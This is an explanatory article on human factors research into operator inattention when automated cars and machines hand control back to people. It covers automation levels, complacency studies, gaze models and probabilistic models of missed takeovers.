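# Modelling operator inattention at handover between people and automated machines

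## Shared control, handover and the inattentive operator

In a handover, an automated machine passes control to a person. Airline pilots, drone operators, chemical plant staff and drivers of cars that can steer and brake themselves all face handovers. The person who has to take over, the operator, may be looking at or thinking about something else, or may be nearly asleep. Engineers and psychologists model this inattention to work out when a machine should give a warning, how long it should stay in control after the warning, and what should happen if nobody responds.

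Suppose a driver is reading while their car travels along a motorway in automated mode. A few hundred metres ahead, cones close the lane, and the car's software cannot drive through roadworks. The car sounds a chime, shows a message and begins to slow down. This signal is the takeover request. The driver has to notice it, put the reading down, look up, find the cones, check the next lane and then steer or brake.

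*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the interval from the takeover request to the driver's first conscious input. Experimenters usually register that input when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10 percent. Some studies end the interval earlier, when the driver's hands are back on the wheel. The review leaves those out because drivers return their hands to the wheel in about the same time whatever the situation, probably by reflex.

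The takeover time must be shorter than the time budget, which is the interval between the request and the moment the automation can no longer continue. If the budget is ten seconds, a driver who first steers after six has four seconds left, but one who needs twelve misses the handover.

### Sharing, supervising and exchanging control

At the roadworks, the car hands all control to the driver. Researchers often call this traded control. Under supervisory control, the automation does the work while a person sets its goals, monitors it and steps in when needed. Under shared control, the person and the automation act on the same task at the same time. The usual example is a steering wheel on which a motor and the driver's hands both exert force, so the driver can feel what the automation is doing.

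A lapse of attention has different effects in each arrangement. A driver who shares the steering still has hands on the wheel when attention wanders, and a sensor can detect a loose grip. A supervisor's lapse may have no visible effect for an hour, until the automation makes a mistake. In an outright exchange of control, the designer can assume from the start that the driver is busy with something else, and the question is how many seconds the driver will need to take back control.

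Researchers use the terms "shared control" and "traded control" inconsistently. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, point out that no single definition of shared control holds across fields, and one sentence in their review misapplies both "traded" and "shared". Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021), in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, use "shared control" for cars in which driver and automation take turns.

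### The driver's duty at Levels 2, 3 and 4

How attentive a driver must be depends on the level of automation. The standard scale comes from SAE International, an engineering association, and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) bases the scale on the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, and responding to them. The task excludes choosing the destination and route.

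A Level 2 system steers and controls speed but detects only part of what matters on the road. The driver has to watch the road throughout, notice what the system misses and correct its errors. Reading at this level is a breach of duty because the automation may fail without requesting a takeover, which is called a silent failure.

At Level 3 the automation performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, and the driver becomes a "fallback-ready user". The driver may look away but must be receptive to a request to take over and respond to it in time. Under the standard, the car keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after the request, but the standard gives no exact figure. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 3 Automated Driving* explains that a mechanical failure outside the automated system may require the driver to take over even without a request.

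A Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a safe state on its own. At the roadworks, a Level 4 car might switch on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder and park while the driver keeps reading. It may offer the driver control first, but safety does not depend on the driver taking over. The standard also allows a manufacturer to prevent the driver from taking over at such a moment if that lowers the risk of a crash.

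Level 4 differs from Level 3 in guaranteeing a safe outcome even if nobody takes over. Some Level 3 cars can pull over when the shoulder is free, but if the driver keeps ignoring the request to take over, a backup function may instead stop the car in its path. The standard has a separate name for this last kind of stop. Calinescu and colleagues, following the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, call it a minimum-risk manoeuvre, the more common term for whatever the automation does when nobody resumes control.

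All of this describes duties. A driver using cruise control who neglects to watch the road "still has the role of driver", according to ISO/SAE International. The specified level of automation defines who should be paying attention, while the models address who actually is.

Manufacturers are now moving in both directions. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis retreating from Level 3, where the manufacturer is liable, the equipment is expensive and demand has been weak. Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* (November 2026) reports that Mercedes had come to "regret" rushing Level 3. The company's new Level 2 system allows hands off the wheel at up to 85 miles per hour (137 km/h), although the driver must still catch silent failures. Its Level 3 system, which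 allows the driver to read, had reached only 95 km/h in Germany.

Other carmakers are still working toward Level 3 or something like it. Volkswagen has begun tests in Hefei and wants to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, 2026). General Motors plans an "eyes-off" system for 2028 that would let the driver watch a film or work on a laptop (Associated Press, *From ‘Hands-Free’ to ‘Eyes-Off’*, 2026).

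### Bainbridge's ironies

People had difficulty standing by to take over from machines long before these cars existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem mainly in process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers automate because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks almost always include monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

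She thought people were badly suited to both. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for only about half an hour. Monitoring gets worse when the automation has performed well for a long time. Plants have tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

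Taking over is no easier. Skills decay without use, so an experienced controller who has spent months monitoring may handle the process like a beginner and set it oscillating. The controller has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. The controller also lacks knowledge of the current situation. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once has no time to do this and decides on minimal information.

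Her remedies depended on how fast things go wrong and what it costs to stop. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. The car at the roadworks fits this scheme awkwardly because it has only seconds and, although it can stop, a car standing in a motorway lane is not safe in the way a cold reactor vessel is.

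### Inattention and its neighbours

Bainbridge treats several conditions as one. Later work separates them, which matters because a chime fixes only some of them.

Inattention in the narrow sense is temporary. The driver's eyes or thoughts are elsewhere, and a good signal can bring them back within seconds. Complacency is a habit of checking the automation less often than its real reliability warrants, and a complacent driver can be wide awake. Whether a behaviour counts as complacent depends on the duty. Reading at Level 2 is a strong sign of it, and reading at Level 3, with the request audible, is ordinary use of the product. (The experiments on complacency come mostly from aviation research.)

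Drowsiness is a bodily state that builds up over a journey and persists after any single alert. In *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Shaikh and Krishnan (2013) therefore compute fatigue from the driver's time in the vehicle and the difficulty of the terrain, and increase the driver's reaction time as fatigue grows. They acknowledge that no existing data show how to combine the two influences, so they check their safety property under a range of candidate formulas.

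Loss of situation awareness means that the operator does not know what is currently going on, and it can persist after attention has returned. In a simulator study by German insurers, UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, 90 percent of heavily distracted drivers had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds and switched the automation off within 7 to 8. First glances at the mirror and speedometer took 12 to 15 seconds, so people drove for several seconds without having checked what was behind them. Operators may also lose track of what the machine is doing. Shaikh and Krishnan cite a finding that up to a third of drivers with adaptive cruise control had at some point forgotten whether it was on.

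Loss of skill is the slowest of these changes, developing over months. No alert reverses it, and a camera pointed at the driver's face will not detect it. A driver who has lost skill may respond to the request promptly and then steer badly.

### The probability of a missed handover

A short formula puts these conditions in relation to the seconds available:

$$P(\text{missed handover}) = \sum_{s} P(s)\; P(T > B_s \mid s)$$

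Here *s* is the operator's attention state at the moment of the request, for example watching the road, reading or drowsy, and *P(s)* is the probability that the operator is in that state. *T* is the takeover time, and *B*ₛ is the time budget the automation allows in state *s*, which may be the same for every state. The second factor is the probability that an operator who starts from state *s* takes longer than the budget. An operator who never responds has an infinite takeover time and counts as a miss. The total is the sum, over all states, of the product of the two factors.

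The formula applies elementary probability to an idea from the literature. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) starts from a 2017 proposal by Marberger and colleagues, who measured a driver's availability as the time budget minus the time a safe takeover requires. A miss occurs when that difference is negative. The formula sums over states because the car cannot observe attention directly and has to infer it.

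Some invented numbers show how the terms interact. Suppose the budget is the same in every state:

| State at the request | Probability of the state | Probability that takeover time exceeds the budget | Contribution to misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Reading | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| Drowsy | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 |
| All states | 1.00 | | 0.080 |

Eight percent of takeover requests are not answered in time. Drowsiness accounts for 5% of driving time but more than a third of the missed requests, which an average takeover time would conceal. Liang and colleagues report that real takeover times are similarly skewed, with a long tail of slow responders.

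Alerts given before any request act on the first factor. If a periodic reminder gets drivers to spend a third of their reading time watching the road instead, misses fall from 8 to about 6.7 percent. An earlier takeover request increases the time budget. Suppose it cuts the chance of a miss to 2 percent for readers and practically to zero for those watching the road, but only to 50 percent for drowsy drivers. The total then drops to 3.4 percent. Drowsy drivers account for about three quarters of the remaining misses, and another second or two would help them little. Slowing the car also increases the time budget, because the car reaches the cones later.

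These levers are not fully independent. Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis in which longer budgets generally went with longer takeover times, so people use part of the extra time. They also cite a warning that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. A designer who lengthens *B* therefore has to estimate *T* again.

How the states are defined also matters a great deal. The table classifies drivers by what they are doing, whereas Calinescu and colleagues classify them by their ability to respond. An attentive driver can respond in time even at the system's top speed. An inattentive driver is in a state that requires the car to stop itself unless the state improves within a set period. Under these definitions, the second factor is close to 0 for attentive drivers, and most of the uncertainty is about which state the driver is in. Observers can see from a video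 that a driver is reading, but they have to predict whether the driver could respond in time.

A minimum-risk manoeuvre changes neither factor. In the example, the driver still misses eight requests in a hundred, but each miss now ends in a controlled stop instead of a car running into the cones. Calinescu and colleagues want the stop kept as a last resort because it can leave the vehicle standing in a motorway lane. They expect inattentive drivers to cause frequent emergency stops even at Level 4, where safety is not supposed to depend on the driver.

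When automation fails silently, there is no takeover request, so *T* has to run from the failure itself and include the time the operator takes to notice it. That time can be long because, as Bainbridge pointed out, an automatic controller may compensate for a growing fault and so camouflage it until the trend is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". If a Level 2 car drifts gently out of its lane, much of the time budget may be gone before the driver has anything to notice.

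## Why attention lapses while the machine is in control

A driver discovers a silent failure the next time they look properly, so the delay depends on how often they were looking while nothing was wrong. People look less once a machine is in control, and they often take in less when they do look. This is partly because watches are long, and partly because the automation is so steady that checking it seems pointless, especially when there is something else to do. People who only watch a job also tend to understand it less well than people who do it.

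### Long watches

Bainbridge relied on vigilance experiments by Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist. He had people watch a hand step round a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as the session went on. Researchers have since found a similar decline among people who watch for network intrusions, drive semi-automated trains or control industrial processes.

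Researchers disagree about why attention lapses. Some think the job is so dull that the operator's mind drifts. Others think that watching for rare, faint signals is hard work and tires the operator out. The disagreement matters in practice because a phone call might rouse a bored driver but would only add to the load on an exhausted one.

A motorway gives drivers more to look at than a blank dial, but they can keep their eyes on it while thinking about something else. Their vigilance can therefore decline without any change in where they look, so systems that judge attention by tracking gaze can miss the decline.

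### Steady automation and competing tasks

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a flight simulation on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did the tracking by hand and managed the fuel. An automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions but missed some, which participants had to catch themselves.

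For some participants, the automated routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes under automation, people with the unchanging routine were substantially worse at spotting the malfunctions it missed than people with the alternating one. When monitoring was the only task, people caught these failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

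Weariness from watching cannot fully explain the lapse, since people who only had to watch did well. Attention lapsed when people also had a competing task and the automation's performance was steady. The steady condition included a routine that performed poorly throughout, so the experiment does not show that people relax because a machine is good, only that they relax more when its performance doesn't change. The distinction may hardly matter for a driver, because a lane-centring system that fails once a month is both good and, as far as the driver can tell, perfectly steady.

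### Out of the control loop

Even a person who keeps watching can lose track. Endsley and Kiris, in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes choices. They compared five levels of control, ranging from people deciding alone to the system doing everything. In between, the system offered advice, acted once the person agreed, or acted unless the person vetoed it. Then the system failed and people had to decide for themselves.

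People with poor situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. Those under full automation could report the basic facts about as well as those who decided by hand, but they understood less well what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone watching a program choose a route can skip the comparison of options they would have to make if they were choosing it themselves.

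A chime that brings the driver's eyes back to the road does not restore the driver's understanding of the situation. NASA training slides describe an earlier failure, "change blindness", in which a person does not notice that something has gone wrong.

If passivity causes attention to lapse, one remedy is to leave the person part of the job. Endsley and Kaber tested this in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), using a control task in which person and computer divided the work in various ways. Having the computer carry out decisions helped most while everything worked, but it made recovery worse when the automation failed.

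### Parasuraman and Manzey's account

Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems of attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over other evidence.

In one account, an operator's inclination to rely on a machine depends on the operator's attitudes and on how reliable and consistent the machine has been. When the workload from other tasks is heavy, the operator acts on that inclination and takes attention away from the automated task, either by looking at it less or by looking without thinking much about what is there, which reduces situation awareness.

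A lapse in attention usually does no harm, because the automation works correctly. The operator has saved some effort with no visible consequence and is a little more inclined to pay less attention next time, a process that the review calls "learned carelessness". When the automation does fail, the operator may overlook the failure or follow wrong advice. Trust then drops and recovers slowly.

Drivers get a small reward each time they look away safely, and with a highly reliable system they get thousands of these rewards before the first correction. This imbalance also helps to explain why expertise protects only partially. In one experiment covered by the review, pilots with about 440 hours of flight experience caught more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed the effect. In another, adding a second crew member to the cockpit did not reduce automation bias.

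The account predicts that a busy driver with a dependable car will check the road less, but it gives no numbers, so it cannot predict whether the driver will look away for two seconds or ten.

### How long the eyes can stay away

In the 1960s, John Senders, an American engineer and psychologist, studied how often drivers need to see the road, using a helmet with a visor that dropped over their eyes. In *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving* (1967), he and his colleagues either fixed how often the visor lifted and let drivers choose their speed, or fixed the speed and let drivers choose when to lift the visor. Drivers slowed down when they saw the road less often, and chose to look more often when the speed was higher.

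Senders explained this by the growth of uncertainty. While the eyes are covered the car moves on, and what the driver last saw gets steadily less useful. At some point the uncertainty becomes intolerable and the driver has to look. In a stripped-down form, which leaves out the forgetting that Senders also allowed for:

$$U(t) = U_0 + h\,v\,t, \qquad t^{*} = \frac{U^{*} - U_0}{h\,v}$$

*U*₀ is the uncertainty that remains just after a look, *v* is the speed and *h* is the amount of new information in each metre of road. *U*\* is the most uncertainty the driver will tolerate, and *t*\* is the longest time the driver will go without looking. Doubling either *v* or *h* halves *t*\*. Lane centring lengthens *t*\* because the driver can tolerate more uncertainty about the car's position while the system keeps it in the lane.

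A driver has several places to look, however. The SEEV model, which Wickens, Goh and colleagues applied to pilots in *Attentional models of multitask pilot performance using advanced display technology* (2003), scores each of them on salience, effort, expectancy and value:

$$P(A) \propto s\,S - ef\,EF + ex\,EX + v\,V$$

*P(A)* is the chance that the eyes go to area *A*. Salience (*S*) is how much the area stands out, and effort (*EF*) is how far the eyes or head must move to reach it. Expectancy (*EX*) is how often something new appears there, and value (*V*) is how much that information matters. The lowercase letters are weights that the modeller sets or fits, so *v* here is a weight, not a speed.

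In an automated car, the value of watching the road stays the same, but expectancy falls because the driver comes to believe, with each uneventful kilometre, that nothing there will need a response. A phone that lights up is salient, and it takes little effort to keep looking at something already in one's hand. According to Wickens, an ideal monitor would decide where to look by expectancy and value. Salience and effort make people depart from that ideal, and a designer can change both by moving a display or making it flash.

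### A model that learns when to look back

Neither formula explains where the driver's limit comes from. In *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025) let a simulated driver find it by trial and error. Their model has three parts, each trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and keeps those that earn the most reward. One part drives, another searches for an item on an in-car screen, and a supervisor decides which of the two can use the driver's eyes.

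The supervisor receives a running estimate of how well each task can be expected to go from here, along with which task the driver is looking at. It does not receive the view of the road or the screen. The driving part loses a point for every tenth of a second off the road, and finishing a search earns a reward that grows with the number of items on the screen. The driving score is multiplied by five in the total. Moving the eyes between road and screen takes 0.2 seconds, during which the driver is not watching the road.

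While the eyes are on the screen, the model estimates the car's position from an internal simulation. This drifts from the truth, because it ignores random disturbances in the steering and its sense of time is slightly off. Written out over *n* steps of a tenth of a second, the paper's rule for uncertainty about position is:

$$\sigma_n = \sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + n\,(\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_\tau^2)}$$

Here *σ*₀ is the uncertainty at the last look, *σ*ₚ is the noise in the car's movement and *σ*_τ is the error in timing. If the driver starts with a clear view, the uncertainty doubles when the time spent looking away quadruples. One glance back may not remove all the uncertainty, because each observation is also noisy.

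In training, the programmers blinded the driving part at random for between 0.2 and 5 seconds, so it learned that high uncertainty tends to lead to penalties. Its estimate of how the drive will go therefore falls during a glance at the screen, and falls faster at higher speed. With lane centring on, the estimate stays higher and the supervisor keeps the eyes on the screen longer. The model predicts shorter glances in curves and longer ones for more complex screen tasks. At the lower speed, it also predicts that the car might do slightly better under lane centring alone than when a driver with imperfect eyesight corrects it.

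Jokinen and colleagues first tuned the model to data from a simulator experiment. People drove at 60 or 120 km/h while searching a display of six or nine items for a target that was sometimes missing, which made eight conditions. The model accounted for 89 percent of the variation between conditions in average glance length and 93 percent of that in task duration. It accounted for only 53 percent of the variation in how far the car strayed sideways, which is the behaviour that causes crashes, and it sometimes predicted too little straying.

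The harder test used recordings from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles, made between February 2022 and February 2023. They contained 27,676 episodes of touchscreen use, with a median length of about 11 seconds, from 7,511 trips. Without retuning, the model reproduced both main patterns in drivers' behaviour, shorter glances at higher speeds and longer glances with lane centring on.

The model explains 97 percent of the variation, but this fit is based on only six averages (three speed ranges, with and without lane centring). The typical error was 1.7, against 0.11 for glance length in the simulator. The paper gives no unit for either, but glance lengths are normally in seconds, and an error of 1.7 seconds in a glance would be large. The model evidently gets the direction of the effects right but is much less reliable on their size. It made glances too long with lane centring and too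 short without it, so it exaggerated the difference between the two, which a designer would want to know.

Lane centring also came with adaptive cruise control in these recordings, and drivers choose when to switch such systems on. If they do so mostly on easy roads, the roads account for some of the extra looking away. Many of the trips were also test drives or employees' commutes, and a carmaker's staff may trust its cars more than its customers do, or less.

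### Where drivers look during automation

The Mercedes recordings cover only touchscreen use, so they don't measure how much of a whole journey people spend looking away from the road. A 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues, in which drivers had other things to do, comes closer to measuring this. Drivers directed 75.4 percent of their gaze at the road in manual driving and 41.2 percent during automation. After a takeover request, the share of gaze on the instruments rose to 40 percent, then fell below 30 percent once drivers regained control.

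In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) studied people who had no other tasks, such as using a phone or playing a game, and had to stay focused on the driving. They recorded the eye movements of 34 participants during manual driving, automation and the transitions between them. The simulator was built around a real Peugeot 308 and could drive itself at Level 3. A tablet showed the speed limit, upcoming events such as roadworks, and how well the car could perceive its surroundings.

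When drivers had nothing else to do, the share of time they spent looking through the windscreen did not differ significantly between automated and manual driving, though the estimate was slightly higher under automation. Under automation, they looked at the speedometer about a third as much as in manual driving, and at the tablet about 1.6 times as much.

Drivers looked at the tablet over five times as much during the transitions as during automation. While taking control back, they looked through the windscreen about a third less than they had under automation. The tablet carried the instructions and the button for exchanging control, so these looks were hardly distraction, but they came when drivers most needed to see the road.

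This, together with the finding by Parasuraman and colleagues that people with only one task monitor well, suggests that automation mainly allows drivers to look away, and that they do so because of a competing task. The comparison is loose because the two driving studies differ in many ways besides the side tasks. The simulator drivers also showed one faint sign of fading attention. As the session went on, they took longer to first look at the road in automated stretches, but less time in manual stretches.

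Cai and colleagues also asked participants afterwards how much they trusted the system, on a scale from 1 to 7. Higher trust was associated with longer looks at the tablet and a later first check of the mirror during automation. However, only eight of the 78 relationships they tested were significant, and about four would be expected by chance at the usual threshold. None of the eight concerned the road. Because the trust question came last, a smooth drive may also have raised trust, which would make it hard to separate cause from effect.

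### Is complacency a fault?

Parasuraman and Manzey's review describes complacency as poorer detection of malfunctions under automation than under manual control. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people monitor machines, objected to this measure in *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour* (2003), arguing that a missed failure proves nothing about the quality of the monitoring. Looking takes time from other work, so when failures are rare, a sensible person looks rarely and will sometimes miss one.

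A textbook inspection problem shows how strong the objection is. Suppose failures arrive at random at a rate of *λ* per minute, every minute that one goes unnoticed costs *c*, and every check costs *k*. Checking every *T* minutes costs *k/T* per minute. A failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 on average, which adds *λcT*/2. The total is smallest at:

$$T^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2k}{\lambda c}}$$

If a failure occurs every 100 minutes on average, and each minute it goes unnoticed is as bad as making 200 checks, the best policy is to check once a minute. If failures become a hundred times rarer, the best policy is to check every ten minutes. An experimenter who counts only failures caught within half a minute would record a detection rate of 50 percent in the first case and 5 percent in the second. The second operator would look very complacent despite following the best policy.

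The same formula justifies much less inattention in a driver at Level 2. With failures at the rarer rate, a look every six seconds is optimal if an unnoticed minute costs two million times as much as a look. That ratio is plausible. If each look costs the driver a tenth of a cent in lost reading, a minute of drifting across a motorway has to cost 2,000 dollars, and a crash easily costs more than that. Moray's defence works best where faults develop slowly and do little harm at first.

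A driver may use their attention well by their own priorities and still expose other road users to more risk than they would accept. Jokinen and colleagues call their simulated driver's behaviour optimal given a weight of five on driving, which they chose to reflect the trade-off between driving safely and finishing the search. They do not claim that multitasking at the wheel is safe or sensible.

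Five hundred trips without a failure are still compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as one trip in 167, although they feel like proof of reliability to the driver. A driver who treats the risk as zero may be checking at a rate that is right only for a car that never fails.

An experimenter has to count how often operators check the machine, and compare that with a standard worked out beforehand, to distinguish sensible sampling from complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported only detection rates, which cannot distinguish the two. Eye movements cannot do so without a standard either. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found that air traffic controllers who missed a conflict after their automated aid failed had looked at the radar less than those who caught it, but both explanations predict this.

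Bahner, Hüper and Manzey came closer in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). Their participants ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with a program that diagnosed faults, and the experimenters knew which readings a person had to check to verify each diagnosis. Participants checked fewer of these readings than they needed to, though those who had been given wrong diagnoses in training checked more than the others. Moray could still reply that verifying everything is too strict a standard when checks take time.

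To settle whether people are sampling efficiently or are complacent, an experiment would tell them the failure rate and the costs, then change both. Efficient monitors should check more often as failures become more common or more costly, roughly in proportion to the square root of the failure rate or cost, while complacent monitors would check as often as before. The experimenter would also have to watch for people who look directly at a failed gauge and do not react, because efficient sampling cannot explain ignoring what the gauge shows.

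## Modelling attention as a state that changes over time

A takeover request can come during a lapse in attention, whether the driver is complacent or monitoring at sensible intervals. The probabilities of each attention state were fixed inputs to the formula for missed handovers. Modellers can instead derive these probabilities from how often lapses begin and how quickly they end.

### Two states and two rates

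In the simplest model, the operator is either attentive or inattentive and switches between the two at random. Lapses begin at a rate *a* and end at a rate *r*, both per second. Over a long journey about as many lapses end as begin, so the share of time the operator spends inattentive settles at:

$$p = \frac{a}{a+r}$$

Suppose a hypothetical driver's lapses begin at a rate of 1/60 per second and end at a rate of 1/15 per second. On average, the driver is attentive for a minute and then inattentive for 15 seconds, so lapses take up 20 percent of the time. If an alert raises the rate at which lapses end to 1/3 per second, the average lapse shortens to 3 seconds and the share of inattentive time falls to 4.8 percent.

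The lower figure holds only if the alert works on every lapse. After a single alert, the probability of inattention moves gradually from its starting value *p*₀ toward the new long-run share *p*:

$$p(t) = p + (p_0 - p)\,e^{-(a+r)t}$$

Five seconds after the alert begins, the chance that the driver is inattentive has fallen from 20 to 7.4 percent. If the alert then stops and the return rate drops back to 1/15, half of that reduction is lost in a little over eight seconds. In this model, a brief alert a minute before the roadworks therefore has almost no effect on the chance that the driver is inattentive at the handover.

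An observation that the driver is attentive becomes out of date in the same way. Ten seconds after a camera has established with certainty that this driver is attentive, the chance of inattention is 11 percent, and after thirty seconds it is 18 percent.

These formulas treat time as continuous, but software usually works in steps and needs a probability of switching at each step. With one-second steps, an attentive driver has a 1.6 percent chance of being inattentive at the next step, close to the rate of 1/60 per second. With ten-second steps, the chance is 11.3 percent. Multiplying the rate by ten would give 16.7 percent, which is too high because some drivers lapse and recover between steps. With thirty-second steps, the same method gives an impossible probability of 2 that a lapse will end. A modeller also cannot reuse a probability calculated for a different step length. A 1.6 percent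 chance per step means roughly one lapse per minute of attentive driving with one-second steps, but one every 12 or 13 seconds with 0.2-second steps.

### When the state is hidden

Since the car has to infer attention, its software keeps a running probability and revises it as evidence arrives. Suppose the car asks the driver to press a button, and a second passes in silence. An inattentive driver would be silent with probability 0.8, and an attentive one with probability 0.3, perhaps because the driver is still reaching for the button. If the probability of inattention was 20 percent beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

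$$P(\text{inattentive} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = 0.40$$

The driver's silence has doubled the probability of inattention, but the driver is still more likely to be attentive than not. An answer within the second would have cut the probability of inattention to about 7 percent.

The software allows for the chance that the driver's state has changed since the last observation, then applies Bayes' rule to the next one. If another second of silence counts as much as the first, and the question itself does not rouse the driver, the probability rises to 62 percent. That is probably too high, because a driver holding a coffee cup is silent in both seconds for the same reason, which makes the second silence weaker evidence than the first.

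This kind of model is called a hidden Markov model. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present one. The standard version also assumes that each observation depends only on the state at that moment, which is not true of the coffee drinker.

Li, Geirnaert and colleagues (2026), in *A hidden Markov model for unsupervised EEG-based tracking of auditory attention*, used two such states for 30 adults listening to a single voice. They measured how closely each listener's brain activity followed the sound. Using one second of data at a time, this measure ranked an attentive moment above an inattentive one only 54.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding the hidden Markov model raised the figure to 83.2 percent, because attention rarely changes from one second to the next and the model can therefore use neighbouring seconds to correct its estimate for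 each one.

A car might not get the same gain, because the 83.2 percent came from analysing whole recordings, where later seconds helped to classify earlier ones. If a driver looks up at second 12, an analyst can infer afterwards that the lapse was ending at second 11, but the car has to decide at second 11. Li and colleagues also made switching from attentive to inattentive as likely as the reverse, which implies that people are inattentive half the time in the long run. That would be far too pessimistic a starting assumption for the invented driver above.

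### Learning the rates

If someone has labelled a recording, we can estimate the rates by counting. Suppose an hour of driving contains 48 lapses, 2,880 attentive seconds and 720 inattentive ones. Dividing 48 by each total gives a lapse rate of 1/60 per second and a recovery rate of 1/15 per second. These estimates are still rough, because with 48 events the usual margin of error is more than a quarter of the rate in either direction.

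Without labels, modellers commonly use the Baum-Welch algorithm, which starts with a guess at the switching probabilities and at what each state looks like in the data. It works through the recording forwards and backwards to calculate the probability of each state at each moment and of each switch between moments. It adds up these probabilities as fractional counts, so a doubtful lapse might count as 0.6 of a lapse. It then uses the totals to update its estimates, and repeats the process until the fit stops improving.

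A poor first guess can leave the algorithm stuck on a mediocre answer. Hwang (2020), in *Take-Over Time Modeling and Prediction for Conditional Driving Automation*, therefore ran a related algorithm from 20 random starting points and kept the best result.

Even with restarts, the two recurring patterns the algorithm finds may correspond to daylight and shade on the driver's face rather than to attention and inattention. One way to address this is to link attention to an outcome, as Calinescu and colleagues do by inferring it from a prediction of how the driver would handle a takeover.

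### Drivers with uncertain probabilities

Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior*, included uncertainty about the switching probabilities in their model. Several people drove four courses in a car simulator, producing over an hour of training data, while a Microsoft Kinect camera recorded their posture. A phone app prompted them to answer calls or texts as they drove. The drivers steered throughout, with no handover, and the aim was to predict how an attentive or distracted person would drive.

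The researchers first grouped similar moments in the data into 50 clusters of road situations, based on the bounds and curvature of the road, obstacles and the car's position in the lane over the next four seconds. They then divided each cluster into three by the driver's posture, based on the positions of the wrists, elbows and shoulders over the previous two seconds. For each of the resulting 150 clusters, they collected the driver's steering over the following 1.2 seconds and calculated where that steering would take the car at about 60 miles per hour (97 km/h).

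Those endpoints determined the transition probabilities. If 10 percent of the trajectories in a cluster left the road, the model moved to an "unsafe" state with probability 0.10. The other trajectories ended in the right or left lane, where a new cluster described the next stretch of road.

A few trajectories cannot fix such a probability exactly, so the researchers used a convex Markov chain. In this kind of model, the transition probabilities may lie anywhere in a given set, and "convex" means that any blend of two members of the set is also a member. They tried two kinds of set. The simpler one puts an interval around each observed probability *p*₀:

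$$[\,C\,p_0,\; (2-C)\,p_0\,]$$

*C* is the modeller's confidence in the measurements. At *C* = 0.6, an observed risk of 10 percent becomes a range from 6 to 14 percent. Over four stretches of road with this risk, the chance of leaving the road is 34 percent using the observed value, and the range widens to between 22 and 45 percent.

The second kind of set admits every combination of probabilities *f* that explains the data well enough:

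$$\sum_j n_j \log f_j \;\ge\; \beta$$

Here *n*ⱼ is how often outcome *j* occurred in the data, and *β* is the worst fit the modeller will accept. This set narrows with more data, whereas the interval is as wide after ten thousand trajectories as after ten.

Raising the "confidence level" that Sadigh and colleagues use shrinks the set, which is the opposite of what happens in ordinary statistics. Their 95 percent setting therefore gives a much narrower range than a standard 95 percent confidence region. A reader who confused the two would think the worst case was better established than it is.

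They tested the method on a model road that ran straight, turned right, turned left and ran straight again, with or without an obstacle just before the first turn. For every combination of probabilities in the set, a program called a model checker worked out the chance of four outcomes and reported the highest and lowest values:

- the driver leaves the road
- the driver finishes without swerving
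- the driver finishes in the right lane throughout
- the driver finishes without braking

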